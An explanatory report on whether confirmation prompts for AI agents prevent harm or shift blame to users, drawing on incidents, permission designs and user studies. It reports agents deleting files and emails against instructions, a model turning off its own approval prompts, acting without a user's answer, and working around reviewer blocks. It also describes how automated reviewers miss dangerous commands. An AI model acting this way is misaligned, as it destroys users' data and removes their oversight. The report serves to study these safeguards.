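# Do per-action confirmations for AI agents reduce harm or shift responsibility to users?

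## What a confirmation prompt does, and whom it can protect

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending email or buying things. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask the user to approve or refuse. This request is called a confirmation prompt, approval prompt or permission prompt. Developers present these prompts as a safety measure. Critics say that users approve them without reading them, much as they accept cookie banners and clickwrap (contracts accepted with a click), and that the prompts mainly make users responsible for whatever goes wrong.

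A case from February 2026 illustrates most of the dispute. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. A folder holding fifteen years of family photographs then disappeared. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of pictures at more than 15,000. In a message quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, the agent said its script had run `rm -rf` on the wrong directory. That command deletes a folder and everything in it, bypassing the Trash. Davidov recovered the pictures through an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*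 describes the episode as an allegation, and the account rests on Davidov's own posts.

### From proposed command to log entry

The model first produces a *proposed tool call*, text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a shell command. Before acting on it, the software around the model runs a *permission check*, which compares the call with built-in rules and the user's settings. The software then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, users can write rules that always allow, always deny or always ask about a given kind of command. Reading a file in the project needs no approval.

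A *prompt* appears only when the check refers a call to the user. It shows the command, or a description of it, with a few possible answers. Some answers do more than approve or reject that command. For example, Anthropic's documentation lists "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and also ends routine prompts for the session.

*Execution* follows the *click*. The command's effect depends on the state of the computer at that moment, so it may differ from what the user expected. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes the contents of whatever folder the variable DIR names, but if the variable is empty, it deletes from the root of the disk. The *log entry* comes last and records what ran and sometimes who approved it. Slashdot reported that Microsoft's Copilot Actions, a Windows agent in testing in late 2025, asks users to approve access to data and logs every action.

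A confirmation prompt can prevent harm only before the agent acts. The log becomes useful afterwards, when someone wants to know what happened and whose decision it was.

It is unclear from the published accounts of Davidov's case whether the command that deleted the photographs triggered a prompt. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* describes the product as always requiring permission before it permanently deletes files. But when Michael and Roesner tried Cowork in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), it requested permission to delete files anywhere in the workspace folder and kept that permission until the session ended. If Cowork worked the same way in February, approving the deletion of Office files would also have allowed it to delete the photographs.

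### Two functions

A prompt's *protective function* is its effect on how much harm occurs, and its *responsibility function* is its effect on who pays or is blamed for that harm. Neither definition depends on motive. A company may add prompts out of concern for its users and still gain a legal defence.

The functions also protect different people. A refusal protects whoever would have suffered the loss, who may not be the person using the agent. The photographs belonged to Davidov's wife, who was not asked for confirmation. A click that shifts responsibility to the user protects the provider, or an employer who deployed the agent, but only after something has gone wrong.

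A prompt can serve both functions, either one, or neither:

| | Responsibility moves to the user | Responsibility stays where it was |
|---|---|---|
| **Less harm occurs** | Users read payment prompts and refuse most wrong payments, but bear the loss on any they approve | A prompt lapses unanswered and the deletion does not run; nobody has consented to anything |
| **Harm is unchanged** | Users approve everything unread, and the record later counts against them | Users approve everything unread, and the provider or a bank covers the loss anyway |

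Claude Code has features close to two of these cells. In its automatic modes, when it recognises that a command would delete the home directory or another critical folder, it displays a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers. This protects an absent user and produces no consent that anyone could cite later. A different mode, `bypassPermissions`, turns off nearly all prompts. The first time a user starts it, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The dialog is not a confirmation prompt in the strict sense, because it concerns no specific action. It may deter some people from using a risky setting, but for those who accept, it serves to assign responsibility.

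Evidence about whether prompts prevent harm therefore does not settle whether they shift responsibility to users, or vice versa. We could find that users refuse almost nothing and still not know whether a court will hold them responsible for the actions they approved. A judgment against one user would not show that prompts had prevented no harm to others. The two questions are still related, because a refused action leaves no loss to allocate, and whether it is fair to make a user bear a loss may depend on how good a chance the prompt gave them to prevent it.

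### How products ask, and what the prompts are for

Products differ in how much a single answer to a prompt covers, and Claude Code offers most of the variants. In Manual mode it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In plan mode it researches the task and writes a plan for the user to approve. When approving the plan, the user also chooses how closely to review the edits that follow. Standing rules approve or block a type of command in advance. Under automated review, a second model checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user.

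By late 2026, automated review had become the norm in Anthropic's products. "Auto mode" is the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. The main exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules, where sessions start in Manual. Anthropic extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Prompts still appear where the user's own rules require them, and they return when the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

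The best description of permissions in OpenAI's products comes from Michael and Roesner's trials in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permissions policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give that approval in advance. Codex, the coding agent, asked for approval by default and offered an automated reviewer that users could switch on. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

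The same paper surveys 21 systems for user permissions that researchers and developers proposed between 2024 and 2026. Only three rely on the user to catch a forbidden action by answering a prompt while the agent is working. Twelve try to reduce what the user has to specify, for example by accepting a policy in plain language or predicting one from the user's request. Eleven express policies in a formal notation, and twelve enforce policies deterministically, mostly with code that involves no AI judgment. None combines low user effort, formal policies and deterministic enforcement. By contrast, four of the five commercial agents relied on prompts at least some of the time. When they didn't, they usually relied on an AI reviewer that the user had little control over. But most of the commercial agents let users change permissions later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow.

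With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner found that the agent created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. They write of an "appearance" of control that exceeds the control users have. An email draft is a low-stakes action, and they were studying closed, fast-changing products from the outside. Still, if a setting doesn't always produce the prompt it is supposed to, it protects users less than its label suggests, and an onlooker may assume that the user approved everything. Here the log would have helped the user, since it recorded that the agent hadn't asked for approval.

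Anthropic describes its prompts as protection. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that asking before the agent runs commands or modifies files "keeps users safe", and *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls approval of every file write and shell command "a safe default". Even after changing the default, the company recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when these affect important production systems.

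Lawyers give more weight to the record that a confirmation creates. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides from a legal conference, says that human confirmation gates "are legal evidence" and create "a defensible record", but the same slide warns that too many approval steps lead users to approve without reading. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, from the law firm Fenwick, suggests that agents pause and show the user a third-party platform's terms before accepting them, or at least log what they accepted. It treats the division of liability among developers, platforms and users as unresolved.

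### The argument that prompts mainly shift responsibility

Put as strongly as it can be, the critics' case runs as follows.

1. A user often cannot tell from a prompt what the action will do.
2. Prompts come often and rarely matter. Attention to a signal of that kind declines, which psychologists call habituation, and users end up rubber-stamping: they approve without evaluating what they approve.
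3. Prompts therefore stop little of the harm that appears in them.
4. Each approval nonetheless leaves a record, and courts, employers and onlookers treat that record as a reason to hold the user responsible.
5. The provider decides when a prompt appears and what it displays, and can see how users respond.
6. A provider whose users carry the losses has less reason to pay for safeguards that work better, such as confining the agent or making its actions reversible.

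So prompts move responsibility to users without making them much safer, and may leave them worse off than if the provider had never asked.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an example of how little a prompt can reveal. An agent runs `make`, a routine command that builds a software project, and a script it indirectly triggers leaks the user's private key and corrupts it. The prompt would have shown only "make". The software blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that users become habituated to prompts, calling a consent gate "a security control with a half-life", and warns against compliance claims that rest on meaningless clicks. The blog's argument is not a measurement, but Anthropic acknowledges the same effect, which it calls "approval fatigue".

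The conclusion depends on two premises, that users refuse few harmful actions and that they are held responsible for what they approve. If users did refuse a good share of harmful actions, the protection might justify leaving them with the remaining losses. If nobody held users responsible for their approvals, useless prompts would be little more than a nuisance. The claim about incentives looks like the weakest of the six. Anthropic has moved most of its users from prompts to automated review and stopped charging its Claude Code subscribers for the extra computation, which would be odd for a company that valued prompts chiefly as legal cover. This does not refute the claim, since a provider may have other legal cover, such as its terms of service.

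The argument's best-known precursor is *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019, first posted in 2016), which describes how responsibility for an action can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system that performed it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators were trying to judge. Elish also discusses a feature Tesla proposed in 2015 that is very nearly a confirmation prompt. The car would change lanes by itself once the driver had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal.

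Elish sets limits that people who later use the phrase tend to omit. She writes about public perception of blame and leaves legal liability aside. She also doesn't expect every automated system to produce a crumple zone. After the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and investigators blamed the software, not the technicians. In *Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) apply the idea to people who use AI agents, giving the example of an agent that books a non-refundable flight without approval. On their account, users can be blamed even when there is no prompt, and a prompt adds an explicit act of consent that others can point to.

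Defenders of prompts point out that users know which files matter and what they meant by "clean up". Anthropic's engineers report that their reviewing model mostly errs on this point, recognising a dangerous action but misjudging whether the user's words authorised it. They write that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. A prompt also halts the agent for as long as the user likes, whereas the crews in the accidents Elish describes had to act in the middle of an emergency. If a user had the information, the time and the power to refuse, it seems fair to hold them responsible for approving the action.

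Many users share that intuition. In *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* (2026), a thread on Google's AI developer forum, a customer who had lost a file said he would dispute his payment. Another user, also annoyed with Google, replied, "But why did you approve the model to delete a file?" No court or contract was involved, and the second user blamed the customer only because he assumed the customer had clicked to approve the deletion.

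Both camps agree that responsibility should follow control, but they disagree about whether a click amounts to control. In Davidov's case, that depends on what the prompt displayed. He had a fair chance to refuse if it showed `rm -rf` and the path of the photo folder, but not if it showed "temporary Microsoft Office files".

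## How a prompt prevents harm, and how much

A confirmation prompt would have saved the Davidovs' photographs only if the deletion had triggered it, Davidov had recognised from the prompt that the photographs were at risk, and he had refused. The agent would then also have had to leave the folder alone instead of deleting it with a different command.

Recognising and refusing are separate steps, since a user can see a risk and accept it, but an onlooker usually sees only the answer. The *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions shown in a prompt that the user refuses, therefore covers both. *Coverage* is the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt at all. Together they give a simple formula:

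> harm prevented = harmful actions × coverage × catch rate × share of refusals that hold

Because the terms multiply, a zero in any of them means that the prompts prevent nothing, however good the others are.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. (All the numbers in this example are assumptions.) Half of the actions trigger a prompt, including 8 of the harmful ones, so coverage is 80%. A refusal prevents the harm 90% of the time. If the user refuses 15% of the harmful actions that trigger a prompt (the catch rate), the prompts prevent 10 × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.9, or about 1.1 harms. With a catch rate of 60%, they prevent about 4.3. Even with a catch rate of 100%, they would prevent only 7.2.

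At five seconds each, the 5,000 prompts take about seven hours of attention, or 6.4 hours for each harm prevented at the lower catch rate and 1.6 hours at the higher one. If an hour of the user's time is worth $50, the prompts are worth the time when the average harm costs more than about $320 at the lower rate, or $80 at the higher one. A mistake that takes ten minutes to undo costs far less than either amount, while the loss of fifteen years of photographs easily exceeds both unless the user can restore them from a backup.

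Five seconds per prompt may be an underestimate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve or refuse every action in a simulated day spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or nearly eight seconds each. At that pace, the 5,000 prompts would take 11 hours. Another group saw only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed the other eight actions, but still spent 120 seconds. Seven of those ten prompts concerned actions beyond the assigned task, which may have needed more thought. Removing the easy prompts seems to reduce the time spent by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of prompts.

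The formula treats all harms as equal. If the two actions that don't trigger a prompt are also the two worst, 80% coverage overstates the protection. Raising one term can also change the others. Asking about all 10,000 actions would lift coverage to 100%, but if the extra prompts pushed the catch rate from 15% to below 12%, users would be less protected than before and spend twice as much time on prompts.

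### Catching harm without refusing everything

A user who refuses every prompt has a catch rate of 100%, but their agent gets very little done. The catch rate therefore means little without the *false refusal rate*, which is the share of wanted actions shown in prompts that the user refuses. This is why Yan reports both completion of required actions and blocked overreach.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of event apart, combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

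> d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means the user refuses harmful and wanted actions at the same rate, so the answers don't help tell the two apart. The table shows four imaginary users, each answering the 5,000 prompts from the example, 8 of which are for harmful actions.

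| User | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | Harms prevented | Wanted actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at random | 60% | 60% | 0 | 4.3 | 2,995 |
| Lenient | 15% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 50 |
| Strict | 60% | 15% | 1.3 | 4.3 | 749 |
| Well informed | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 50 |

The lenient and strict users are equally good at telling harmful actions from wanted ones (they have the same d′). The strict user needs less evidence before refusing, and so prevents about three more harms but also refuses some 700 more actions the agent was supposed to take. If each of those refusals takes a minute to sort out, together they take nearly 12 hours, more than reading all the prompts did. When harmful actions are this rare, urging users to be more suspicious produces many false refusals for each harm prevented. A prompt that makes harmful actions easier to recognise raises d′, so the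 well-informed user catches as many of them as the strict user with a fifteenth of the false refusals.

The measure assumes that users' impressions of harmful and wanted actions follow bell curves of equal width, and it has no finite value when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as often happens when someone answers only a few prompts. It can still be useful for a whole group. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of overreach and completed 94.1% of the required actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. But 7 of the 18 actions they saw were overreach. Harmful actions are much rarer for real users, who may well do worse.

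### When the agent never asks

A confirmation prompt can prevent harm only if it appears. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete but told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent deleted more than 200. Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which one command, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

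Yue blames *compaction*, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. When a long session fills the space a model has for text, the software condenses the earlier text, and an instruction can be lost. The cause remains unsettled, although Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* presents compaction as established. Gizmodo reports that the agent later acknowledged remembering the instruction and having "violated" it. That is weak evidence of what text the model had available during the deletions, since a model can give a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the cause.

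On either account, Yue's safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. Yan cites the incident to show that such an instruction "is not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary". A permission check in the surrounding software, set to ask before any deletion, would have worked regardless of whether the model remembered her instruction or how much weight it gave it. Yue was about as willing to refuse as a user can be, but coverage was zero, so she never saw a prompt. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that did not guarantee it would continue to do so.

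### How often agents ask when they should

Many products rely partly on the model to decide when to ask, so which actions prompt a confirmation depends on the model's training and instructions. The most direct published figures are now dated. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, describes a browser agent that was supposed to get explicit confirmation before actions such as making payments, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Later that year, OpenAI reported that a new version of Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases that called for it, up from 92%, and in all the cases involving financial transactions.

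Developers can now adjust which actions require confirmation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to follow a written confirmation policy that developers can customise. The same model may therefore ask about a purchase in one product and not in another. Asking too often is also a failure, and by March 2026 OpenAI was testing its models for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations".

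The newest figures, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), measure bad outcomes instead of the number of questions asked. OpenAI tested its models with and without the default confirmation policy on tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files.

| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
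|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy removed more than half of Sol's bad outcomes but only about an eighth of those of Astra, the newer model, which did better without the policy than Sol did with it. As models improve, confirmation may have less harm to prevent, although it still made a clear difference to purchases. These figures aren't coverage rates, because a model that has read the policy may act more cautiously without asking anything, and a bad outcome may come from an action the policy doesn't mention. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so bad outcomes should be less common in ordinary use.

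The card also describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead without an answer from the user, after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its written reasoning. By contrast, Claude Code's countdown prompt denies the command when the user is absent.

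An agent can also remove prompts that would have appeared later. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged 34 responses for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one, the user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra put the helper on a schedule and turned off its per-action approval without asking, so every later run would go ahead without those prompts.

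### Refusals that don't hold

Evidence on the last term in the formula is mostly indirect. OpenAI tests what its agents do after an automated reviewer, not a person, has blocked a command and told them to avoid similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of trials, or 7.3% in a slightly updated version of the test. It nearly always retried a similar command, though in 0.3% of trials it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no attempts in either version.

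Both models were more persistent when the obstacle came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. How often an agent works around a user's refusal probably depends on the wording. A bare "no" to one command doesn't obviously rule out a different command with the same effect, whereas the reviewer's message does. The worked example assumes that 10% of refusals fail, which seems too high for explicit orders and too low for a bare "no".

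A retry that triggers a new prompt is less dangerous than one that avoids the check, but it gives the user another chance to approve a harmful action by mistake. If someone refuses a harmful action 60% of the time and judges each prompt independently, they will refuse it twice in a row only 36% of the time and three times in a row 22% of the time. Most people would presumably remember just refusing, so the chance that they refuse every prompt should fall more slowly than this, unless they conclude that approving is the only way to make the agent stop asking.

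### Harm prevented without a refusal

Prompts can also prevent harm by changing what users ask for. Someone who sees a request to read their bank transactions may realise that their task description was too broad and rewrite it. The agent then never proposes the later actions that would have caused harm, so the number of harmful actions falls while the catch rate stays the same. In a rough parallel, a third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the agent started. Their "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without a prompt, but also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

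Other users will abandon the task. That prevents any further harm, but if the task was worth doing, it amounts to wrongly refusing every remaining action. Prompts could also encourage people to hand over riskier work because they expect the agent to check with them. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much people can safely entrust to an agent.

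Counting refusals misses all of these effects, and most experiments like Yan's would too, since everyone in that study supervised the same scripted day and nobody could give the agent a narrower job. To measure the effects, researchers would have to let people choose their own tasks, randomly assign some of them to get prompts, and compare the total harm and work completed in each group.

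## What experiments with agent prompts have found

No published experiment seems to have measured whether confirmations reduce real harm. Researchers have mostly measured how often people catch bad actions, in settings where those actions could do no real damage. The rates differ widely between the two studies closest to an ordinary confirmation prompt. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. In Yan's study, from the same month, people who answered a prompt for every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

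### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it.

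Testers refused 143 of the commands. Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
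| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the testers' rate is only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 15% of the commands that automated review blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Blocking every command that either the testers or automated review stopped would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

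Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while automated review blocked a steady share throughout. Habituation would produce this decline, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. Either way, the 13.6% refusal rate is an average over early and late prompts, and the rate for someone who answers hundreds a day may be closer to 5%.

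Because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, we also can't tell how the ability to catch them varies between people. Perhaps a seventh of the testers read every prompt and would have caught nearly every dangerous one, or perhaps all of them read about one prompt in seven. Both would produce roughly 143 refusals, but finding the careful people and giving them the important approvals would help only in the first case.

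The testers worked in a disposable environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Approving a destructive command there is hardly a mistake, and some of them may have seen it that way. People with their own work on the machine would presumably take more care. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made the testers more careful, though this effect was probably weaker.

The figure for automated review comes from a test that suits Anthropic's reviewer. The test used "clearly dangerous" commands, and Anthropic designed the reviewer to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The reviewer does worse when the danger is harder to see. Anthropic had earlier reported that it missed 17% of real cases in which the agent was overeager. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately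 ambiguous tasks, particularly because some file edits escaped review. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode, on tasks where an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. A person who saw only the command would also have had difficulty spotting the danger. Harm occurred in at least 35% of the tasks under every system, though the version of auto mode they tested used a small OpenAI model as the reviewer, so that result may not apply to Anthropic's own reviewer.

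The study also appeared in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default a week later. According to the post, business customers who had adopted auto mode were producing about 25% more code contributions, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to welcome the result. The post doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't easily judge how obviously dangerous they were. Still, the choice of commands can hardly explain why people approved six out of seven of them, because obvious danger should, if anything, have helped the testers too. Willison, who wanted independent confirmation of other security claims in the post, accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11%.

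### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry and paid them $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The 113 people in the analysis supervised the same scripted assistant as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven of its actions were necessary for those tasks, and seven were overreach.

The 34 people in the per-action group approved or refused every action. For the 44 in the automated review group, a model had already sorted the actions into those to allow and those to refer to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. Each rule either always allowed the assistant to act, required it to ask first, or never allowed it to act.

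Per-action approval blocked 59.6% of overreach, automated review 53.9% and user-written rules 39.6%. Participants let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead in the per-action group and 96.9% under automated review, and completion was also high with user-written rules. The shares of overreach prompts that participants approved were as follows:

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
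|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
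| **All overreach prompts** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

Most people evidently saw nothing wrong with the phone call. Excluding the call, the per-action group's catch rate would be 68%. The call also shows that an assistant can overreach without causing harm, and a participant who liked the idea of a lounge pass made no obvious mistake in approving one. It is harder to defend the third of the per-action group who let the assistant permanently delete a work record that nobody had asked it to touch.

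Automated review worked differently in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's model couldn't block anything, so people made every refusal. If the system had blocked every action the model referred to participants, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions: binning a promotional email, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Participants let those three go ahead 89% of the time, but they also let through nearly half of the overreach.

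The experiment involved no real money, messages or files, and it compressed a day into 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after weeks of prompts. Yan assigned people randomly at first but later recruited extra people only for the group with user-written rules. This probably didn't create the difference between that group and the per-action approval group. Among the 94 people from the randomised phase, user-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, compared with an adjusted 20 points in the full sample. But only 16 of those 94 had written rules. The difference between user-written rules and automated review is less certain, since it wasn't statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

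### Why user-written rules blocked less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they saw prompts for 199 of this group's 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133. "Allow" rules let through only another 15. If these participants had approved prompts at the same rate as the per-action group, the design would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did. So the shortfall came from how they answered the prompts.

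Part of the difference could be a selection effect, because people who banned a category never saw prompts for it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. But selection can't explain the whole difference. Even if participants would have refused every action that an "allow" or "never" rule settled for them, they would still have approved 133 of 245 actions (54%), compared with 40% in the per-action group.

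Yan's data don't show why participants who wrote rules approved more. They may have assumed that any action they were asked about had already passed a check. Participants' own earlier answers didn't hold them back much. Before the simulated day, they said how they wanted the assistant to handle several examples. Later, 56 prompts concerned overreach actions that matched an example the participant had marked "never", and participants approved 24 of these actions.

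Few participants committed themselves in advance, which may be partly because the categories were broad. A ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, while ten chose "never", even though every private-data action in the script was overreach. They couldn't have known that no legitimate request would turn up. Yan argues that choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise. Postponing it didn't reliably save time either, once the time spent writing rules was included.

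### Why people refused 13.6% in one study and 59.6% in the other

A low catch rate may reflect leniency rather than an inability to recognise harm. d′ allows a fairer comparison because it measures how well people distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, separately from how readily they approve actions. It is about 1.8 for Yan's per-action group.

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands (z = −1.10), but the company didn't publish how often they refused ordinary ones, so we can't calculate their d′. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, d′ would be 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, d′ would be zero, and their answers would not have distinguished the two kinds of command at all. If they refused only 0.2%, d′ would be 1.8, the same as for Yan's participants, and the testers would have been just as good at spotting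 danger but much more willing to approve commands.

That isn't as strange as it sounds, because harmful prompts were much rarer in the coding sessions. Suppose someone wants to make as few mistakes as possible and treats a missed harm as no worse than a needless refusal. They should refuse only when the action is more likely to be harmful than wanted, which puts their cut-off at

> cut-off = ln(wanted actions per harmful action) ÷ d′

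Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the cut-off is measured in standard deviations above the midpoint between the two bell curves. When d′ is 1.8, the curve for harmful actions is centred 0.9 above that midpoint. With Yan's mix of 11 wanted actions to 7 harmful ones, the cut-off is 0.25, and the person refuses about 74% of the harmful actions. If only one action in 50 is harmful, the cut-off rises to 2.2 and the same person refuses about 10%.

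That is close to what Anthropic's testers did. Treating the two mistakes as equally bad would be reckless on a real computer, but it isn't unreasonable when the harm is imaginary. The rarity of overreach could therefore explain much of the gap, even if no one was worse at reading prompts. Yan's data don't directly support this explanation, though. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts in the automated review group and 39% in the per-action group, yet people in the automated review group refused a slightly smaller share of it. Perhaps ten prompts are too few for anyone to work out how common overreach is.

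Fatigue explains the smaller part of the gap in refusal rates between Anthropic's testers and Yan's per-action group. Even early in their sessions, the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, more than 40 points below Yan's group. Their refusal rate later fell by another 12 points.

The wording probably matters more. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a coding prompt shows a command whose effect the user has to work out. But plain language alone doesn't guarantee that users will catch most unsafe actions. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw a conventional prompt with a short description refused only 45% of unsafe requests.

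Participants also had different tasks in the two studies. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and they had nothing else to do. The coding testers had a programming task, which each prompt interrupted. An occasional prompt before an obviously important step may get more attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people supervising a web agent on sites with manipulative designs almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order.

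Differences between the participants look like the weakest explanation, since people hired for a coding study presumably understand commands at least as well as non-programmers understand travel bookings. Evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors that passed the visible checks, and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when an attacker had compromised their agent, and that experts did worse in some scenarios.

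The two August studies differ in all these ways, so their results don't show how much each difference contributes. The rarity of harmful prompts and the competing task seem the most plausible causes, and both are normal in real use. If they are the causes, 59.6% is too optimistic for a busy programmer, while 13.6% may be too pessimistic for someone whose agent asks for confirmation twice a day in plain words.

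### Noticing a problem in time

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows what careful review involves, although participants reviewed finished code rather than requests for permission to act. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. People usually spend a few seconds on a permission prompt. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five, so they usually didn't know they had missed something.

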